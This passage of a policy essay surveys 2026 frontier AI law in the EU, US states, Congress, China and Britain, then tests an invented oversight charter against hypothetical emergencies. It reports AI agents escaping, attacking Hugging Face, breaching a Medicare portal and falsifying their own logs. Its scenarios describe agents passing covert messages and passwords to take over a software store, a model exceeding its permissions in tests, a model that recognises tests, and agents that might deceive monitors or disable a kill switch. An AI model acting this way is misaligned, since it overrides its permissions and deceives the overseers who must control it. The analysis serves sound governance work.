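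On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about their escaped agents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in an interview that the Commission had received incident reports from the companies but asked because it still didn't know how many incidents there had been or which had happened in Europe (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said it had learned of some from the press, and that developers themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

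Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say formal proceedings may follow in December or January. On 4 December a spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As far as the public knows, the Commission has not yet used these powers to evaluate a model, order a measure or fine a developer.

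It is also unclear how far the Act applies inside a developer's own laboratory. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether it covers the agents' break-ins. The Act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's sources say that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's position is probably strongest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two days before its agents began attacking Hugging Face. It is weaker on the unreleased prototype that did most of the damage. Withdrawing or recalling a model affects only customers. The Commission might be able to present a limit on internal use as a way of reducing risk, but no article of the Act expressly lets it pause a training run.

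Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. He takes the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a sign of how it will behave. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023, within months of that law taking effect, which made other platforms take the rules more seriously. But it took two years to impose its first fine on X, of €120 million, in December 2025, and at that speed a decision about the agents of 2026 would arrive in 2028.

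### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and describe how far they used outside evaluators, although the law doesn't require them to use any.

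Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. They have 15 days to do so, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, which is more than most governments require on internal use.

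However, its definition of an incident is narrow. It covers a stolen or uncontrolled model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured no one. OpenAI's agents did falsify their own logs, so the deception rule might apply, but a lawyer could argue either side. The breach of the Medicare portal probably wouldn't count. Even if it did, OpenAI would have reported it to a California office with no duty to tell Australia.

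Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. No official can use SB 53 to order a test, a safeguard or a halt. A developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and SB 53 did not prevent this.

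In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma. The state trusts developers to design their own precautions, but makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies a role in checking it. That evidence can inform stricter laws later. They think much depends on early choices, such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials sort incident reports by urgency. They concede that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to AI systems that automate AI research.

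This is a reasonable defence of SB 53 as a first step, since a legislature that knows little about a danger can hardly write good rules about it. But checking a developer's claims doesn't reduce a risk unless someone can act on the result. The later jobs of the report's contributors also show how few people work in this field. One writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, now works at OpenAI.

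New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's law closely. Developers must send incident reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators gave up that ban, among other provisions, in amendments they agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul before she signed the act that December. The ban would have let the attorney general challenge a dangerous release itself rather than a missing document, though it would not have given any official the power to halt a model.

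Illinois legislators passed a frontier AI bill, SB 315, in 2026, shortly before the main federal draft appeared. Ziosi and colleagues describe both it and New York's law as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53.

Two further California measures concern the people who check developers. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it in 2025, let the attorney general license private verifiers and gave developers they certified a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405, as the state Assembly passed it in 2025, required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency from 2027. The agency would publish a list of them and take complaints about misconduct. A register makes bad auditors easier to spot, but auditors also need somewhere to report a dangerous model, and neither measure gives whoever receives such a report the power to stop the model.

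### Bills in Congress

The most serious federal proposal is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page draft on 4 June. *US Federal*, by the law firm DLA Piper, lists the draft's main provisions for frontier developers as reporting duties, mandatory outside audits, whistleblower protection and civil penalties. The audit requirement goes further than SB 53. The list does not include a power to halt a model.

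The draft would also write CAISI into law, which would make it harder for an administration to let the unit decline, as it reportedly did in June. The Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director, who would oversee evaluations of AI systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). But the director would be responsible for testing and would owe the job to the same official who halted Fable 5 by letter.

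In exchange, the states would lose much of their power over frontier developers for three years. DLA Piper thinks the clause could displace the laws of California, New York and Illinois. According to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the states would keep most of their authority over how businesses use AI and sell it to consumers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thinks that the clause makes it do more harm than good as written. That judgement would be easy to share if the three state laws let officials stop a model, but California's and New York's mostly require paperwork. The merit of the trade therefore depends more on whether Congress would improve its own law within the three years.

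By late July, Obernolte and Trahan had introduced the part on audits and transparency as a separate bill (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). De Mooy mentions another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after receiving a report of a serious incident, but would not make any of the people notified responsible for dealing with the danger.

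A Senate bill does name an official and allow a kind of halt on releases. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Under it, the Secretary of Energy would run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that released such a model without taking part, or without handing over the code, weights and data the Secretary asked for, would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no standard that the model must meet, so a developer that complied could release a model that had failed every test. The Secretary would later propose a permanent system to Congress.

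As far as is publicly known, neither chamber has passed any of these bills. Any that have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### China and Britain

China's rules on generative AI have applied since August 2023. A company that offers the public a service that can influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. In practice, this process works as permission to launch. Officials can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious.

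The accompanying technical standard sets pass marks, which Western laws lack. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The limit on wrongful refusals is a good idea for any regulator, because it stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything.

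But the list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values" and consists mostly of forbidden content, discrimination and infringements of other people's rights. A model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computers. The rules also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese developer's internal agents would fall outside them, much as OpenAI's fell outside American law. The regulator publishes lists of the services it has registered, but the public can't see which ones it has refused. A company can ask for reconsideration or sue under general administrative law, but Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party, and a challenge to a central government department normally goes back to that department first.

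Before winning the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful AI models. Its government's AI policy update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on such models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator, though the government is free to reject its advice. Separate regulators now deal with privacy, broadcasting, medicines and other fields, and a general-purpose model can cause problems in all of these fields without clearly being any one regulator's responsibility. A single regulator would resolve that, but Parliament would still have to decide what the regulator needed to prove, what it could order and who could overrule it.

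### Who has to decide after a report arrives?

Far more of these laws and bills require developers to disclose information than give officials the power to stop a model. The EU, California and New York require developers to report incidents, and the main federal draft would do the same. Of these, only the EU lets officials take a model off the market because it is dangerous. China can keep a service from the public, but mostly for reasons other than danger. The Senate bill would penalise the release of a model only when its developer had failed to cooperate.

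Existing powers to stop an AI system come with either a usable standard or a credible appeal, but not both. A Chinese company knows the pass mark but has little hope of winning in court. A European developer can appeal to independent judges, but it doesn't know how much evidence justifies a recall, and the emergency power has no time limit. These powers also concern whether a system is publicly available, while the worst incidents of 2026 began in training and testing.

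The most common gap is smaller and would be easier to close. Nobody has to decide by a set date whether a model may keep running after California's Office of Emergency Services receives a report or Brussels receives an alert from the scientific panel. Virkkunen's office had incident reports from both companies and was still asking basic questions in November. Lawmakers could require regulators to answer each serious report in writing without giving them any new power to halt a model, though the answers would soon show where that power was missing.

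| Law or bill | Who decides | Evidence required | What they can order | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, through its AI Office | An evaluation raising serious concern, for steps to reduce a risk; only "necessary and appropriate" for a recall | Information, tests, safeguards, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines; no express power over training | The Court of Justice, usually slowly; no duty to act on an alert |
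| State frontier laws (California and New York; Illinois's is similar) | Nobody decides on a model; the attorney general decides whether to sue | A breach of a reporting duty or, in California, of the developer's own framework | Nothing directly; a court can impose penalties | Ordinary courts, for penalties |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, in their 2025 forms | Private verifiers decide on certificates; nobody decides on a halt | The verifier's standard; AB 1405 covers only auditors' conduct | Nothing that stops a model | The state can act against verifiers; AB 1405 adds a complaints channel |
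| Great American AI Act (draft) | No official with a known power to halt; CAISI's director oversees evaluations | Developers' reports and outside audits | Civil penalties | No known review of a decision to leave a model running |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill) | The Secretary of Energy runs the tests | Participation and full access; no safety standard | Daily penalties for releasing a model without taking part | No special appeal |
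| China's generative AI rules | The Cyberspace Administration | Published pass marks, mostly for content | Refusal to register, correction, suspension | Reconsideration, then courts that are not independent |
| United Kingdom | Nobody | None set | Nothing specific to frontier models | Nothing to review |

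## How would a complete charter work in practice?

No existing law or bill settles all four specifications, but proposals published in 2026 contain most of the parts. A drafter who combines them has to choose between conflicting rules, and can then test the draft against hypothetical emergencies to find where it fails.

### Where the published designs agree and conflict

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe two institutions that are easy to confuse. One is a supervisor, an independent team inside each developer that can stop certain activities. The team takes a concern to a named senior manager, then to the developer's board, and then to an outside body, with a time limit at each step. The person who can order the stop does not report to the chief executive. All participating developers pay into a common fund, so none pays its own supervisor.

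The paper's term sheet describes the other institution, the outside body. Its five to seven members would read developers' public answers about who can stop a model and publish a judgement on each. They would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. No contributor could supply more than 20 per cent of the budget, so the body would need at least five contributors. It would have no power to stop anything. Elsewhere, the paper makes it the only body that can extend an emergency stop, but the term sheet gives it neither the authority nor the staff to do so. A charter has to assign that job to someone who can weigh technical evidence within days.

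De Mooy asks five questions about government reviews of AI models before release: which models they cover, how long they can last, who gets early access, how a developer can challenge a decision, and what the public will learn. Her answers would let a developer predict, before finishing a training run, whether the model would need a review. Every review would end in release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named law. Each year, the government would publish how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews had taken and what it had decided. If it kept failing to report, the legislature would have to decide whether to renew the scheme.

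Two proposals from November would give officials more power. A four-member panel convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended letting the state order an emergency shutdown when a developer refuses to contain a dangerous system. Large developers would also have to show they can shut their models down, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). None of this was law by early December. On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for federal legislation that would let the government block models it deemed unsafe after independent tests. The outline also includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build its successor, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports.

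All these plans depend on outsiders being able to tell whether a developer has complied. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, maintain that they can, because outsiders can verify and independently audit some limits on developing and deploying frontier models. De Mooy and Rosenbacke et al. also agree on much of the procedure, including written reasons and an appeal to someone other than the original decision maker.

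De Mooy would let the developer release its model if the review period ended without a decision, which protects developers from slow officials. Rosenbacke and colleagues would instead make the next step wait until the developer had completed the checks it had listed in advance, which protects the public if those checks are unfinished. Since a developer can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights, a charter can sensibly use De Mooy's rule for hosted access and delay publication of weights until the checks are complete.

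In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball rejects a single licensing body because he thinks the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one body to handle and licensing would concentrate too much power. He wants private organisations to do much of the work of verifying safety claims. But by June he was also arguing in Hyperdimensional that the industry needed clarity, and recalled that even most committed libertarians in the cryptocurrency business had come to prefer predictable regulation to sudden government action. A charter can meet part of his objection by having independent testers gather the evidence and letting the official act only on listed triggers, though she would still hold considerable power.

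Representative Greg Casar has the opposite objection. He wants Congress to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, so the oversight body would have no case-by-case decisions to make about those systems.

### An example charter

The table contains an invented charter for an American oversight body. It is an example to test rather than a recommendation, and another drafter could reasonably choose different numbers.

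| Subject | Example rule |
|---|---|
| Models | The charter applies to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to any other model that shows a listed dangerous capability in tests. |
| Decision maker | The President appoints an administrator and a deputy with Senate approval. The deputy acts if the administrator is away, has a conflict of interest or does not answer within an hour. |
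| Advice | A technical panel, funded by a compulsory fee on developers, assigns independent testers and publishes findings. It cannot issue orders. |
| Triggers | A tester reproduces a jailbreak that unlocks a listed capability; an agent contacts a network or another test run without permission; a model fails a safety test published in advance. |
| Developer's duties | After an agent trigger, the developer suspends the run within one hour. It reports every trigger within 24 hours. |
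| Proof | Before release, the developer must show that the model is safe enough for the stated use. After release, the administrator must show that a trigger probably occurred, and the developer must then show that it can safely continue. |
| Orders | She may demand information, require tests or a safeguard, limit access, delay release, pause training or testing, or withdraw a model. She must choose the least restrictive order that would work. |
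| Emergency orders | She needs an independent reproduction of the danger or two records from separate origins. The order takes effect at once and ends after five days unless a tribunal outside her agency confirms it. |
| Time limits | No order lasts more than 45 days without new evidence. A release review lasts up to 30 days, not counting time when the developer owes evidence. If she misses that deadline, the developer may offer hosted access but may not publish the weights. |
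| Appeals | A developer has ten days to appeal to the tribunal, which has 30 days to decide. The loser may go to court. |
| Decisions not to act | She must answer every reported trigger in writing within five days. The panel, a state attorney general or an organisation that the model has harmed may appeal against her answer. |
| Publication | She publishes each decision within two days, with her name and reasons. Dangerous details stay secret until a stated date. A president who overrules her must also sign and give reasons. |

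The 24-hour reporting deadline is stricter than those in most proposals. California's panel suggested 48 hours for critical incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would require quarterly disclosures about the automation of AI research, and an extra one within four business days of a material change. Four business days is a reasonable time to report that a company has automated more of its research, but too long to report that an agent has escaped onto the internet.

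*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for options between those two extremes, and the range of orders provides them. In June, Commerce had a severe measure but no mild one.

Americans for Responsible Innovation illustrated its plan with a story about a fictional developer, Unicorn AI, whose next training run will use about four times the legal computing threshold. The writer of such a story can choose an ending that favors the plan, so each situation below includes something the example charter handles badly.

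### A competitor reports a jailbreak

A developer's hosted model has passed its review and been on sale for three days. On Thursday morning, a competitor reports prompts that make the model write working attack code.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Thursday, 09:00 | The competitor sends the prompts to the administrator's duty officer, who records its commercial interest. |
| 10:00 | The technical panel assigns a tester and sends the developer the prompts. |
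| 17:00 | The tester has obtained working attack code in 14 of 20 attempts. The same prompts fail on three older models. |
| 18:00 | The developer tells the administrator that it can block such requests for everyone by 20:00, but will also block about one in ten legitimate coding requests. |
| 18:30 | She signs an emergency order requiring the filter. The rest of the model stays available. |
| Friday | She publishes her reasons without the prompts. |
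| Tuesday | The tribunal confirms the order. |
| The next Monday | The tester finds that an improved filter stops the attack and blocks few legitimate requests. The administrator lifts the order. |

Attackers who already knew the prompts had 11 hours to use them after the competitor's report. An official who needed no evidence could have shut the model down by 09:30. The example charter allows that delay to provide some assurance that the report is true.

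In a worse case, the competitor leaves out a step by mistake and the tester fails in all 20 attempts. The administrator has no grounds for an emergency order, although by the Wilson formula the true success rate could be as high as 16 per cent. She can require more tests, but the model keeps running in the meantime, and people may be harmed if the competitor was right.

If the developer judged its own safety, it might well add the same filter just as quickly. But it could also dismiss the report as a competitor's exaggeration. The competitor would then have to either drop the matter or publish the prompts, which would help attackers.

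If the government acts at its own discretion, without published rules, customers could lose access to the whole model, as they did with Fable 5. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rules.

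If nobody had authority, even inside the developer, the report might sit in a customer support inbox while each team assumed another was dealing with it.

### Staff see unexplained agent traffic

At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a monitor at another developer shows that agents in a cybersecurity test are leaving messages for one another in a shared software store. The engineer on call thinks the messages are harmless, but the agents had no permission to contact other runs, so at this stage the example charter requires him to suspend the test by 3 a.m. regardless.

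The developer's head of security reports the trigger at noon. Within two hours the administrator orders the company to preserve its records and to let the panel's tester question the engineer. On Sunday the tester reads the messages and finds that the agents have been sharing passwords. On Monday the software store's access log, which the agents could not alter, shows that they used one of those passwords to take control of the store.

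The messages and the log come from separate sources, so the administrator signs an emergency order pausing every test that uses the store. The tribunal confirms the order on Friday. By then the developer has rebuilt the store, and an outside team spends the next three days trying to break out of the new one. The team fails, the tester finds no new messages between agents, and the tests restart on Wednesday, eleven days after the alert.

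The most useful rule in this case is the one-hour suspension, which requires no official. But most alerts will be harmless, and they will still interrupt tests. If a developer has 100 such alerts a year and each stops one test for six hours, it loses 600 hours, the equivalent of one test running for 25 days. A large developer can absorb that loss, but its staff may grow tired of the interruptions and give agents such broad permissions that almost nothing counts as unauthorised. The charter must therefore also require the developer to file each test's permissions with the panel before the test begins.

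In June, OpenAI's staff could choose whether to let the evaluation continue, a choice the engineer does not have here. They let it continue, and the Hugging Face attack followed about two weeks later. OpenAI's newer internal rules would probably stop the run, but the company would still decide when to restart it and whom to tell.

Even an official with unlimited discretion could not act on traffic she had not heard about. Where no authority exists, the organisation under attack may be the first to act. A court can act later. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The lawsuit began four months after the attack.

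### A failed alignment test and a competitor's launch

A third developer has published a rule that its models may exceed their permissions in at most 1 per cent of test runs. Its new model does so in 24 of 400 runs, or 6 per cent. A competitor has just released a similar model, so the developer asks to release its own anyway. It argues that a refusal would only send customers to a product that is no safer.

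On day 1 the developer files its safety case and reports the failed test. The developer has the burden of proof, but the administrator can't fairly reject its argument without checking it, so the panel runs the same test on the competitor's model. By day 6 the tester has found 22 violations in 400 runs, which shows that the developer was right about its competitor.

This does not oblige the administrator to approve a second unsafe model. The competitor's result is also a trigger, and on day 8 she orders the competitor to turn off the tools that let its model act without a person's approval. She allows the developer to release its model with the same restriction. Neither company gains an advantage from the other's failure, and customers can still use both models to answer questions and draft text.

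On day 25 the developer returns with a retrained model that has committed no violations in 400 runs. Normally, that would put the true violation rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But in 140 of those runs the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The administrator treats the result as missing evidence and keeps the tools off. The developer appeals, and the tribunal could reasonably decide either way, because nobody knows how to prove that a model that recognises tests will behave as well outside them. The example charter settles who loses when the evidence is unclear, but both sides would want it to settle more.

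If the developer judged its own safety, it could cite the competitor and release the model on day 1. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both contain exceptions for a rival's conduct. The developer might also decide to wait, as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos Preview in April, but Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing it.

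If officials could decide each case privately, each company would negotiate with them separately, and neither would know whether the other had received the same terms. If there were no authority, both models would be on sale with their tools enabled, and the next developer to fail a test could point to two unsafe competitors instead of one.

### An absent or captured administrator

The example charter names a deputy, but a president could leave both posts empty. The charter could prevent this gap by listing existing officials who take over automatically, as governments do for other important posts. The listed official would also need the charter's powers. Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force would not have them automatically, because his job is to develop plans for responding to AI threats, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*.

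A captured administrator is harder to deal with. She might want a job with a developer after leaving office, and so answer every trigger at that company with "no action needed". The panel can appeal, the tribunal can send the decision back, and anyone can spot the pattern in the register. A waiting period before she may join a developer would weaken the motive. These rules work if only the administrator is compromised, but if the president wants the developer left alone and has chosen an administrator and a tribunal who agree, the two can give plausible written reasons for doing nothing every time.

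The administrator might also use her powers to punish a company she dislikes. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, advise against creating any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. The example charter's best protection against persecution is that orders end automatically. This doesn't protect the public if the administrator is too friendly to a developer to issue an order at all. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that every supervisor needs a supervisor, so the chain of review has no end.

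### A developer that withholds evidence

The example charter gives a developer little reason to stall before release, because the 30-day clock stops while the developer owes evidence, but stalling could help the developer after release. A drafter can remove that advantage by letting the administrator presume that a missing record would have supported the allegation, unless the developer shows that it lost the record innocently. California's panel would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may know which records are missing.

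Testers can be too accommodating as well. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that developers keep working with them. The example charter reduces that pressure by having its panel choose the tester, which California's panel also suggests considering.

A developer can't disclose evidence that it doesn't know it has, whatever the charter requires. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it searched old records, weeks after the event. The administrator can order such searches and check how thoroughly staff did them, but she can't be sure that they found everything.

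### A model released abroad

Suppose a foreign developer publishes the weights of a model that can write the same attack code. The administrator can do little more than forbid American companies from hosting it, and her orders against American models now prevent less harm.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that American limits would also slow Chinese developers, who would have less capable American models to distil and less advanced technology to steal. This is plausible for developers that rely heavily on American work, but the limits would not stop one that had already caught up.

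An agreement between the US and Chinese governments would help more. Martin and Kelly argue for one in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Just Security, 2026). It would last only if each country could detect cheating by the other. A drafter could prepare for an agreement by letting the administrator exchange test results and inspectors with a foreign counterpart, but an American statute cannot create that counterpart.

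American developers might also leave to escape the charter. Wiblin doubts they could do so quickly, since a company can't move all its researchers out of California within a few months. He thinks a legal challenge is a bigger risk to California's plan.

### A court that strikes the charter down

Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that restricting an open release, or customers' access to a hosted model, would be a prior restraint, a government order that prevents speech in advance. American courts rarely allow prior restraints. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to bear the burden of proof and go to court promptly, and allowed only a brief restraint before a judge ruled.

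The five-day emergency order comes fairly close to those conditions, though the tribunal would probably have to be a court. The rule that a developer must prove its model safe before release meets none of them. If judges decided that releasing a model was protected speech, Congress could rewrite the charter to put the burden of proof on the administrator from the start. She would then lose many cases in which the evidence was unclear, including the one about the model that recognised its tests. Neither developers nor someone drafting the charter would yet know how the courts would rule.

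### A system faster than any official

The example charter gives staff an hour to suspend a test. An agent that takes one action a second can take 3,600 in that time, so an hour is too long for such systems, and the administrator's five days are irrelevant.

The drafter can replace the hour with an automatic stop. As soon as a monitor detects an unauthorised connection, it cuts the agent off from the network, and a person has to approve any restart. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to how stock exchanges suspend trading when prices move past a preset level. An outside observer should watch the developer test the stop, as California's panel would require for shutdowns generally. Wiblin adds that under the panel's plan, a company's AI systems must not be able to compromise its kill switch.

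That requirement may be impossible to meet, because an automatic stop fails if the agent can deceive the monitor or disable the switch. The agents in the OpenAI incident had already falsified their own logs. If engineers can't build a reliable stop, the remaining option is not to start the system. Rosenbacke and colleagues classify the decision to let a system run beyond human response time as irreversible and require two people to approve it beforehand. In the example charter, these could be the administrator and the developer's head of safety, and either could refuse.
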